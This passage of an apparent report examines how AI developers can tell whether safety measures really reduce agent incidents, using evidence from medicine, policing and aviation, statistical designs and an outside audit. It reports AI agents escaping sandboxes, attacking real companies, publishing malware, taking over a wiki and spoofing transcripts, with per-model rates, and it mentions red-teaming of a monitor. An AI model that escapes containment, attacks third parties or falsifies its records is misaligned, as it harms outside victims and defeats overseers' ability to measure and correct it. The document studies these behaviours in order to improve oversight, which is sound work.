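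The second programme aims to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care, through measures such as hand washing, better skin disinfection and prompt removal of unneeded catheters. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) followed units mostly in Michigan for up to 18 months. *‘Matching Michigan’* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2012) evaluated an English programme modelled on the Michigan one.

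| Programme and place | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, 8 hospitals in 8 countries | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| | Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Checklist, 101 hospitals in Ontario | Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| | Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Catheter programme, 103 units, mostly in Michigan | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Catheter programme, over 200 units in England | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days (adult units) | 3.7 | 1.5 |

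Complications fell at all eight hospitals, and Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit the effect of any long-term trend. But the figures for individual hospitals raise doubt about whether the checklist caused the improvement. At one hospital, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, the share of patients who received all six steps fell from 67% to 64%, and complications still fell from 7.5% to 5.5%. The checklist may have worked through team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure. Or staff may have done better because they knew that someone was studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found it difficult to separate this from the effect of the checklist.

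Neither decrease in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything close to a halving. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have distorted its results too. However, surgical results tend to improve over time, which should have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

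Urbach and colleagues also point out that when thousands of hospitals adopt a checklist, many will improve by chance, and those hospitals are more likely to publish their results. In Ontario, three hospitals had significantly more complications after adopting one, and six had significantly fewer, any of which could have reported a success.

Supporters of the checklist can reasonably reply that the Ontario study may have measured the effect of telling hospitals to use it more than the effect of using it. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010, a figure that the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape found hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that required the checklist, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. In a Longwoods commentary, critics who had helped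 to introduce the checklist across Canada also objected to the study's methods. An AI developer can avoid this ambiguity by recording how many runs the new practice actually covered.

The Michigan figures have different weaknesses. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no baseline data, 40 of them because they started the programme immediately. These missing baselines probably don't explain the result, since the fall was even larger among the 53 units with continuous data. But the units also introduced a daily goals sheet, a programme against pneumonia and a wider effort to improve safety culture during the same period. Pronovost and colleagues could not randomise the starting dates, because every team wanted to choose its own, and the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the programme.

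In England, four groups of intensive care units joined the programme in steps. Infections fell by 60%, but *‘Matching Michigan’* concludes that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement across the health system. The decline didn't speed up after staff had their training, and infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, which drew on observations of some of the units, reports the compatible finding that staff already knew and widely used the recommended practices, even in two units outside the programme.

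Measurement was also changing. In 16 of the 17 participating units observed, staff said they had begun collecting infection data because of the programme. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections. This does not prove that Michigan's improvement was also a trend. Infection Control Today reports that English units started with half Michigan's infection rate, so the programme had less to improve.

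### Three ways to separate the change from its surroundings

An interrupted time series uses the rate for each month instead of one average before the change and one after. The developer fits a line to the earlier months and checks whether the later ones depart from it:

expected rate = starting level + trend × months elapsed + jump at the change + change in trend × months since the change

In the example of the steady decline from 20 to 5, the jump and the change in trend are both zero, so the developer would see that its new practice had made no difference. It could also see from the monthly figures whether it had introduced the practice after a sudden spike.

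A developer using this design needs enough months of data before and after the change to see a trend, and it has to apply the same detector to all of them. It should avoid switching models near the date of the change, because the analysis can't separate the effects of two events in the same month. If it plans several changes, it should space them out. *The effect of the multimodal intervention including an automatic notification* describes a hospital in Daegu, South Korea, that introduced three infection controls on separate dates, the first two only four months apart. An AI developer with a few incidents a month would struggle to measure separate effects over so short a gap.

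In a staggered introduction, teams adopt the change at different times, in an order the developer chooses at random. Teams that haven't yet adopted it show what happens without the change. In the invented example below, three groups of teams adopt a new sandbox in successive quarters. The figures are incidents per 100,000 runs.

| Group | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
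|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 (new sandbox) | 6 (new sandbox) | 5 (new sandbox) |
| B | 20 | 16 | 6 (new sandbox) | 5 (new sandbox) |
| C | 20 | 16 | 12 | 5 (new sandbox) |

Group A's rate falls by 60% in the second quarter, when it gets the new sandbox. The rate in the other two groups falls by 20% in the same quarter without it. The fair comparison is between the groups in that quarter, when the rate is 8 with the sandbox and 16 without it, which shows that the sandbox halves the rate. The third quarter shows the same effect, with a rate of 6 with the sandbox and 12 without it. By the fourth quarter every group has the sandbox, so there is no group without it to compare against.

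Comparing teams that adopt a change with teams that don't suits monitors, sandboxes and rules for testing partners. It doesn't suit changes to training if all the teams use the same model. Teams can also spoil the comparison by copying each other. Haynes and colleagues gave this as their reason for not assigning the surgical checklist to operating rooms at random.

The third design, a concurrent comparison, uses the old and new practices at the same time. For each run, a developer could randomly give the agent either the old instructions or the new ones. Both groups then share the same month, model and mix of tasks. If agents can leave messages or accounts for later runs to find, as they did in AISI's hacking challenge, the developer should randomly assign whole environments instead of single runs.

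Anthropic similarly replayed key moments from the transcript in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, making small changes to the text the model read. In the unmodified version, the model took some action against the company's system 69% of the time, though usually it only read data. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the user's instructions cut it to zero. Because the model and the situation were otherwise the same, this is good evidence for one of Anthropic's new rules, that testing partners must state in every prompt what is out of scope. However, the evidence comes from a single incident, and other models may follow such instructions less reliably.

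To test whether a change to training caused an improvement, the developer has to train two models. Anthropic compared two models trained from the same copy of Mythos 5, saved midway through its training. One became the released Mythos 5. The other spent more time in alignment environments, which are practice tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks are impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. On the ten-point scale for biased reasoning, the saved copy averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the model with more time in alignment environments 2.8.

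That is better evidence than a comparison of successive models, because the two branches share most of their training. But each branch apparently had only one model, and training the same way twice can produce models that behave differently. Testing each model many times doesn't remove this variation. To account for it, the developer would have to train several models per branch, which is expensive for a large model but may be feasible for a small one.

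Anthropic had an earlier chance to make this comparison. Before release, it trained one version of Mythos 5 with early alignment environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Even a clear gap would have had two possible causes, because the versions also differed in how training penalised unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the version without the environments because employees found it much more usable, but now considers removing them a mistake.

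### Repeating the same scenarios on each new model

A developer can also repeat a fixed set of scenarios on every model, which keeps the mix of tasks and the detector the same. Anthropic's replication of the summer's break-ins is the most detailed public example. In one scenario, an agent gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. In another scenario, the agent gets ordinary technical work that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

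| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Over 150 runs, the gap between Mythos 5 and the two newest models in the hacking exercise can't be luck. But Mythos 5 is the wrong baseline for judging Anthropic's training as a whole, because it was by far the worst of the eight models. The other five averaged 24%, so the newest two were no better than what Anthropic had usually produced. Mythos 5's 82% is probably a fair measure of that model, but a company that has just trained an unusually bad model will probably do better with the next one even if it changes nothing, which is a form of regression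 to the mean.

The scenario is also a problem because Anthropic based it partly on the incident in which Mythos 5 published its malware, and a test built around one model's worst behaviour will tend to make that model look worse than the others.

The sandbox results are stronger evidence of progress. Both newest models tried to escape less often than every other model in the table, and the rates had been falling before Mythos 5 interrupted the decline. But the table can't show which part of training caused the improvement. Anthropic suspects that removing training environments in which models could cheat helped, but says it hasn't confirmed the cause. The measures it took in response to the July incidents also can't explain the earlier part of the decline.

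Anthropic adds several caveats of its own:

- An AI auditor runs each scenario and actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. This also means that different models don't face exactly the same test.
- The results depend on how Anthropic built the auditor, and the company is wary of using them to rank its models precisely.
- Nobody knows how often such conditions occur in real use.
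- Mythos 5, like the newer models, did severe harm only when it appeared to believe that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models reached that conclusion less often, which accounts for some of their lower rate.

The last caveat matters most for a claim about real incidents. Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation and attacked it, whereas a model that does harm only when it correctly recognises a simulation may be safe outside one.

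A fixed set of scenarios also has to leave room for improvement. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried it out. Only the model from the company's experiment with flawed training environments did so, in 38% of runs. The scenario could be used to detect that a later model was much worse than Mythos 5, but not that it was better, because Mythos 5 already scored zero.

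### Rates that developers have published from real activity

Developers have occasionally published comparisons based on real use. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's responses, down from 4.8% for its older model o3, on conversations chosen to represent ChatGPT's real traffic. Such conversations represent ordinary use better than adversarial scenarios do. If both models answered the same prompts, the mix of tasks can't explain the difference. But OpenAI had replaced the whole model, so the figures are evidence about GPT-5 as a whole, not about any single change in how the company trained it. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI's monitor was equally good at spotting deception by each model.

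In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in recent ChatGPT traffic. This is closer to a true before-and-after rate, but OpenAI didn't give the two rates behind this percentage, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. The kinds of conversation could also have changed between the two periods. OpenAI warned that conversations about suicide and self-harm are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably.

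Anthropic has published rates from its training runs, which are real activity inside the company even though they involve no customers. It measured how often a model did something reckless or dishonest in certain computer and website tasks and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Late in training, this happened in 0.14% of episodes for Mythos 5, 0.21% for Opus 5 and 0.022% for Mythos 5.1.

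By this measure, Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. Opus 5 did worse, although it did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated hacking exercise. The models trained on different mixes of tasks, and Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the environments where the behaviour occurred. A lower rate may therefore mean that a model trained on fewer faulty tasks, which reflects better environments more than a better model. Anthropic could separate the two effects by running each finished model on the same sample of old environments.

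### When waiting for a baseline would be dangerous

All these designs face an obvious objection. A developer that knows its test machines can reach the internet must not leave them connected for three months to count how many outsiders its agents attack. The people at risk have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and a more precise estimate would not make up for the harm to them.

The objection is right about severe hazards, which the developer should fix at once. The developer can still get a baseline from stored transcripts of past runs. Anthropic searched its own transcripts while its hacking tests were on hold. To find out how much the fix matters, the developer can recreate the fault in a sealed simulation and compare agents' behaviour with and without the fault.

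The objection to making one group wait for a safety measure is weaker when nobody knows whether the measure works. Ontario's hospitals adopted a checklist that many doctors believed would save lives, but the benefit didn't show up. A safety measure can also have side effects. Anthropic left the early alignment environments out of Mythos 5 partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, though later experiments suggested otherwise. When a measure's effects are this uncertain, a group that waits a few weeks isn't losing a proven protection, and the comparison may show that the measure should be strengthened or dropped.

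Most measures can't start everywhere on the same day. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for staff to review them by hand, and others needed an updated classifier. Giving the riskiest environments the strictest checks is sensible, but it means that any difference between early and late restarts would mostly reflect the difference between safe and dangerous environments. A developer could keep the same priorities and randomise the order only among environments of similar risk. Some environments have to wait for reviewers anyway, so randomising the order wouldn't add to the delay.

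Before starting, the developer should also decide what would end the waiting early. If a severe incident occurs in a group that hasn't yet received the new safeguard, or the groups that have it are clearly doing better, everyone should get it immediately. Medical trials commonly have such rules, with an independent committee that monitors the results and can recommend stopping. If the product team is eager to ship, or the safety team is eager to be proved right, the developer has good reason to give that decision to people on neither team.

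## How pressure distorts the figures

Even when a good research design protects a comparison from coincidence, the people who supply the figures can still distort it. An AI developer's engineers, reviewers and managers all know how much a falling incident rate would benefit the company. They can produce one without lying, by leaving doubtful cases out of the incident register or grading them as slightly less severe than they would have last quarter.

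### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) proposed two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that people now usually treat as one. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it ...".

Campbell's first law is about corruption of the number, and his second is about corruption of the work the number is meant to monitor. He illustrates both with police departments that were judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers corrupted the number by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. Justice was also corrupted, because burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed. An AI developer would suffer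 the second kind of damage if its staff stopped reading transcripts because reading them turns up incidents.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later.

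Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, and this can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose faults on a checklist predict which test environments will have breaches, and managers start rewarding teams for short fault lists. Engineers will fix the faults on the checklist first and leave the others, so the lists will get shorter but predict breaches less well. Similarly, training a model against a detector can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without lowering the true rate.

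The size of the distortion depends on how much people have to gain, and neither law specifies it. Campbell notes that people in Chicago trusted census figures more than election results, although officials guarded the vote count far more closely. He thought the public was right, because jobs and power had long depended on the votes and very little had depended on the census.

### How a rate can fall while agents stay the same

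In the sandbox example, agents escape 40 times in 100,000 runs. Detectors find half the escapes and staff record half of those, so the register has ten entries. Suppose the company ties bonuses to the recorded rate, and four groups of employees each alter the figures by a fifth to make the rate look lower.

| Cumulative changes | Recorded incidents, on average | Runs | Recorded rate per 100,000 runs |
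|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Staff record 40% of what detectors find instead of 50% | 8 | 100,000 | 8 |
| Reviewers regrade a fifth of the entries as too minor to count | 6.4 | 100,000 | 6.4 |
| Engineers narrow the detectors, which now find 40% of escapes instead of 50% | 5.1 | 100,000 | 5.1 |
| Planners add 25,000 trivial runs in which no agent could escape | 5.1 | 125,000 | 4.1 |

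The recorded rate falls by 59%, and agents still escape 40 times.

Each change also has an innocent explanation. Engineers narrow detectors to reduce false alarms, reviewers want to concentrate on serious cases, and companies find new uses for short, harmless tasks. An outsider who sees only the final rate can't tell whether the company made a change for these reasons or to lower it, and the employees themselves may not be sure.

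### Injuries that never reach the log

The best evidence of under-reporting comes from workplaces where researchers could compare a company's own records with records kept by someone else. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, studied 38 contractors on a large construction project in the north-western United States. The contractors had logged 3.1 injuries per 100 workers, but medical records showed that they should have logged 10.9.

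The researchers also surveyed 1,390 of the workers about safety climate, meaning how seriously they thought their company took safety. Contractors with a poor climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47% at contractors with a good one. If two such companies both had ten of these injuries per 100 workers, the one with the poor climate would log 1.9 and the other 5.3. A client who relied on the logs to choose between them would hire the company with the poor climate, believing it was almost three times as safe.

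Some injuries go uncounted even earlier, because workers don't tell their employer about them. Probst and Estrada (2010) asked 425 employees in five high-risk industries about their own accidents and found about 2.5 unreported accidents for each reported one. These figures depend on workers' memories, a weakness the construction study doesn't have.

In 2012, researchers had good evidence that companies miss many injuries, but much weaker evidence that rewards for low injury rates were the reason. *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers offered such rewards and 56% required drug tests after an accident. Experts and industry officials told the GAO that both practices may discourage reporting. But the GAO found only two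 studies that had examined the effect of incentive schemes on reporting, and neither detected an effect.

### Police records and ambulance times

For *Crime-Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014), the police inspectorate checked more than 10,000 reports of crime across all 43 forces in England and Wales. It estimated that police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, with higher rates for violent crimes (33%) and sexual offences (26%). Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them wrong. They blamed heavy workloads, weak supervision and ignorance of the rules as well as pressure to meet targets.

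Police forces then tightened their recording. In the year to March 2015, recorded violence against the person rose by 23%, while the national household survey, which asks people whether they have been victims, showed no significant change in violence. Anyone who relied on the police figures alone would have concluded that violence was rising sharply. An AI developer that tightens its own recording should expect a similar rise in recorded incidents, and will need its own equivalent of the household survey to tell whether incidents have become more common.

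English hospitals show that a target can both improve a service and corrupt its figures. From 2001 the government published ratings of hospitals and ambulance services, and managers of badly rated ones could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in early 2004. Much of this improvement was probably real, because patients were also more satisfied. But some hospitals brought in extra staff for the week when the government measured waiting times. Others left patients in ambulances outside, because waiting time was counted only from when patients came in.

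Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. At some services the recorded times had a spike just below eight minutes and a gap just above it, and inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" their times. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% at some services to over 50% at others. Local practice may explain part of that range, but managers had considerable freedom over which calls counted toward the target. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported progress was real, since nobody had audited the figures systematically.

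An AI developer can look for the same spike in its severity grades. If it publishes only incidents at grade 2 or above, and reviewers first score each case on a finer scale, honest scoring should not produce a spike just below grade 2. A spike that appears there in the quarter when publication starts would be a reason to have someone else regrade those cases.

### Making the baseline look worse

A developer that wants credit for an improvement has an incentive to record as many incidents as possible before the change. Campbell mentions rumours that some American school programmes gave their first test in a way that kept scores low, so that pupils would appear to improve more by the second test.

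Suppose a developer investigates the first quarter intensively and finds 32 of its 40 escapes. It then introduces new training and returns to routine monitoring, which finds 16 of the second quarter's 40 escapes. The recorded rate halves even though the training had no effect.

A company can overstate its progress without intending to mislead. After a bad incident, it may search its old records thoroughly and use the results as its baseline. Once the alarm has passed, it returns to everyday monitoring, which detects a smaller share of incidents. Anthropic's 2026 searches could easily become such a baseline, and comparing their results with a later count from everyday monitoring would make the company's progress look greater than it was.

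A company that expects credit for improving will want a high figure before the change and a low one afterwards, and both incentives exaggerate the improvement. If it expects only trouble for every incident, it will prefer low figures throughout.

### When more reports are a good sign

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found more detected medication errors in hospital units whose staff rated their teams and nurse managers more highly. Edmondson, a management scholar, had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. Over six months, investigators gathered errors from staff reports and patients' charts in eight units at two hospitals. The ratings came from a staff survey. The highest unit's rate of detected errors was about ten times the lowest.

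Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about errors. She had a second researcher observe the units and interview staff without knowing the error counts or the survey results. He found that nurses in some units discussed mistakes openly, while those in others expected blame and kept quiet. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

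Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each unit really made. Some units with high counts may have had sicker patients, who need more drugs and give staff more chances to make errors. Still, the blind observer's observations make Edmondson's explanation much more convincing than the survey alone would.

A rise in reports after a developer encourages openness could therefore mean more incidents or more complete reporting. A company could also misuse Edmondson's finding by attributing every rise to its healthy culture. To tell the two explanations apart, it needs an estimate of incidents that doesn't depend on whether staff speak up, such as one from a search of randomly chosen transcripts. If reports double while that estimate stays level, staff are reporting a larger share of the incidents, but if the estimate doubles too, the agents have got worse.

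### The pressures on AI developers now

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes the public offering as the largest ever. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall after a bad disclosure would cost shareholders $15 billion. Employees who own shares would also lose money, including any who decide what counts as an incident.

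Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI", even a competitor's, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks include models gaining access to third-party systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of this.

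A stock listing also creates some pressure to be honest, because American companies can be held liable for misleading statements in their filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how much these filings reveal about AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

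| What the filings contained | Share of the 1,901 incidents |
|---|---|
| The type of risk, both before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| The type of risk, but only after the incident | 5.2% |
| The type of risk, but only before the incident | 0.4% |
| No mention of that type of risk | 50.0% |

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). If a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

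These gaps don't prove concealment, because the law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. One misleading search result won't matter to an investor in Alphabet, Google's parent. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, which rarely cost the company anything. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but a general warning that agents may misbehave gives neither a count nor a rate of incidents. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private during the period, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

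Investigations and disclosure duties can make the record of incidents more or less complete. Since October the White House has demanded immediate disclosure, and Hoefer reports that its AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for it. That should lead companies to report more. But Hoefer also notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would find all of that useful, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff to write less down. The internal record would then get worse even as the company met its duty to report.

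Press coverage mostly hurts developers that disclose incidents. The police in Philadelphia learned about the false tip because Anthropic told them, and then publicly criticised the company for taking so long. The criticism was fair, but a developer that never searched its transcripts would have avoided it.

There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has falsified an incident count. But a developer can keep a case off its list without falsifying anything, by deciding that the case doesn't meet its definition of an incident. OpenAI, for example, decided that its agents' takeover of a German wiki was not a security incident.

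### Whether developers should publish their rates

One argument for publishing the rate is accountability. Customers, legislators and the people an escaped agent might harm have a legitimate interest in how often agents escape, and a developer that keeps the rate private can claim progress without evidence.

Publication can also change behaviour. From 2010, American law required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines the rule didn't cover. Injuries fell by 13% relative to the other mines, and citations for safety violations by 11%, even though the records had already been public elsewhere. Mine owners report injuries themselves, so that drop could partly reflect underreporting. But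 government inspectors issue the citations, so the drop in citations makes it much more likely that the mines really became safer.

Companies can learn from shared records about failures they haven't had yet. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice. They credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths.

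The main argument against publishing incident rates is that honest companies would look worst. The construction study suggests how large the penalty could be, and AI developers differ even more in how hard they search for incidents. Customers who compared the published rates might take their business away from the company that detects incidents best. Its competitors would learn that searching loses sales as well as taking staff time.

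Compulsory disclosure can also become uninformative. After the US securities regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed to them. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, a company's disclosures then became a weaker sign of later breaches, much as Goodhart's law would predict.

The mining evidence is the strongest on either side, but mines have inspectors who produce their own figures, and AI developers have nothing comparable yet. Publishing incident rates alone now would probably reward developers that detect few of their incidents. It would be better for each developer to publish its rate with the share of incidents it estimates it detects, and for readers to follow each company's trend instead of ranking companies. Readers could then credit a developer for searching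 carefully. A developer could still exaggerate its detection rate, and only an outside audit could check it.

### Protecting the people who report

Aviation has the best-known system for getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

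The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, therefore took over the programme in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Its staff remove identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA also waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

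The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports, but it can't supply a baseline. NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common the problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some people have more reason to report than others. A pilot who fears a penalty has a strong reason to file, since filing can protect against one. ASRS is useful for discovering hazards, but measuring how often they occur requires other methods.

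Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary, anonymised database at NIST for AI, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. The split is sensible because confidentiality could keep victims from learning about a breach. But anonymity will be harder to provide than in aviation, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of companies that train the most advanced models. A report about a thousand agents coordinating on a message board would identify the company even if NIST removed all names.

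AI engineers also have different reasons to stay silent than pilots, who fear for their licences. An engineer who reports a colleague's badly built sandbox mainly fears their employer. California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. However, those protections centre on catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53, so they may not cover an engineer who reports a near miss with a single stray agent. To protect such reports, a developer can promise in writing not to punish people for honest mistakes they report promptly, though, as with pilots, the promise shouldn't cover deliberate violations.

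Another remedy is to separate the data that staff supply for learning from the figures used to decide bonuses, promotions and product launches. Engineers could report freely to the incident register because nobody's pay would depend on the number of entries. To judge performance, the company would use the failure rate in a random sample of transcripts read by people outside the product teams, which employees can't lower by keeping quiet. This works for frequent failures, but in the sandbox example only one run in 2,500 contains an escape. Reviewers would have to read about 12,500 runs to find five, so the company would still depend on detectors and candid staff to learn of escapes.

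Paying people for each report would reverse the problem, since they would file trivial cases. Using several indicators makes gaming harder, because someone who improves one figure dishonestly may leave a trace in another. Campbell expected this to help, though he acknowledged that other researchers doubted it. He put more hope in people with no stake in the result. In Texarkana, schools hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid them according to the pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test, and an outside evaluator discovered this.

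## How outsiders can check a developer's own figures

Someone who audits an AI developer's incident rate needs to have no stake in the result, just as the evaluator who caught the contractors in Texarkana had no stake in the pupils' scores. The auditor also needs the developer's records, since almost nobody else holds them.

### An audit in five steps

In the sandbox example, agents escape 40 times in 100,000 runs and the incident register lists 10 of them. An auditor who sees only the register can't know about the other 30.

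The auditor first traces each entry in the developer's incident register back to the original records. This means finding the transcript, checking the date of the run and confirming that the event meets the written definition of an incident. These checks catch false alarms, duplicates and incidents that staff have assigned to the wrong quarter. They can't reveal missing entries, so a register that listed one well-documented incident and omitted all the others would pass.

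Transcripts may also be unreliable. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined after the Hugging Face breach were spoofed. An auditor should therefore compare each transcript with records that agents can't alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

The second step works in the other direction, from the records to the register, to check that the register is complete. The auditor takes a sample from a list of every run the developer launched and checks whether the incidents in those runs were entered in the register. Flagged runs are the best place to begin. Suppose the detectors flagged 500 runs, 20 of them real escapes, and staff entered ten of those escapes in the register. The auditor can find the other ten by reading the 490 flagged runs that aren't in the register. The 20 escapes that the detectors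 missed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among 99,500 unflagged runs. The auditor would have to read about 5,000 of those, on average, to find one.

Next, the auditor's own reviewers grade a sample of cases without seeing the developer's grades or the dates. The sample should include cases that staff dismissed as too minor to count. Honest disagreements should go both ways. If the two sides disagree on 12 cases and the developer gave the lower grade in ten, the probability of a split at least that lopsided, in that direction, is:

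(66 + 12 + 1) / 2^12 = 79/4,096, or 1.9%

The three numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get 10, 11 and 12 lower grades out of 12. A result like this would suggest that the developer's reviewers are systematically lenient, though it wouldn't prove bad faith.

The fourth step is to recompute the denominator from records that the safety team doesn't keep, such as logs from the scheduler that allocates computing time, billing records and invoices from outside testing partners. If planners had padded the total with 25,000 trivial runs, outsiders could detect the padding by breaking down the runs by length and permissions. Invoices can also reveal batches of tests that nobody searched for incidents. Even preparing for an outside review made Anthropic's count more complete, because it found the batch containing its fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR.

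Finally, the auditor plants 20 staged escapes in sealed copies of the developer's environments, tells only one or two senior people, and counts how many reach the register. If detectors flag ten and staff enter five, the developer records about a quarter of its incidents. The ten real entries would then imply about 40 real escapes, which is the true number in this example. But with only 20 planted cases, the 95% interval for the recorded share runs from 9% to 49%, so the true number could be from about 20 to 115. With 200 planted cases and 50 entries, the range narrows to roughly 32 to 52. Neither range accounts for chance variation in the ten real entries, and both will be too low if planted cases are easier to spot than real ones.

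Planting cases differs from attacking a monitor to see if it can be beaten. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise, published in March 2026, in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Such an exercise helps developers repair a monitor, but it doesn't measure what share of ordinary incidents the monitor misses.

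### What a sample can't rule out

In its widest search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for review, leaving about 472 million unflagged. If an auditor read a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts and found no incidents, then by the rule of three, up to 3/300 (1%) of the 472 million, or about 4.7 million transcripts, could still contain one.

Millions of undiscovered break-ins are very unlikely, since victims would have noticed some of them. But that judgement rests on other evidence, and the 300 transcripts can't support it. To lower the upper limit to 100 transcripts containing incidents, the auditor would have to read about 14 million transcripts and find no incidents. At ten minutes each, this would take one person nearly 1,200 years of full-time work.

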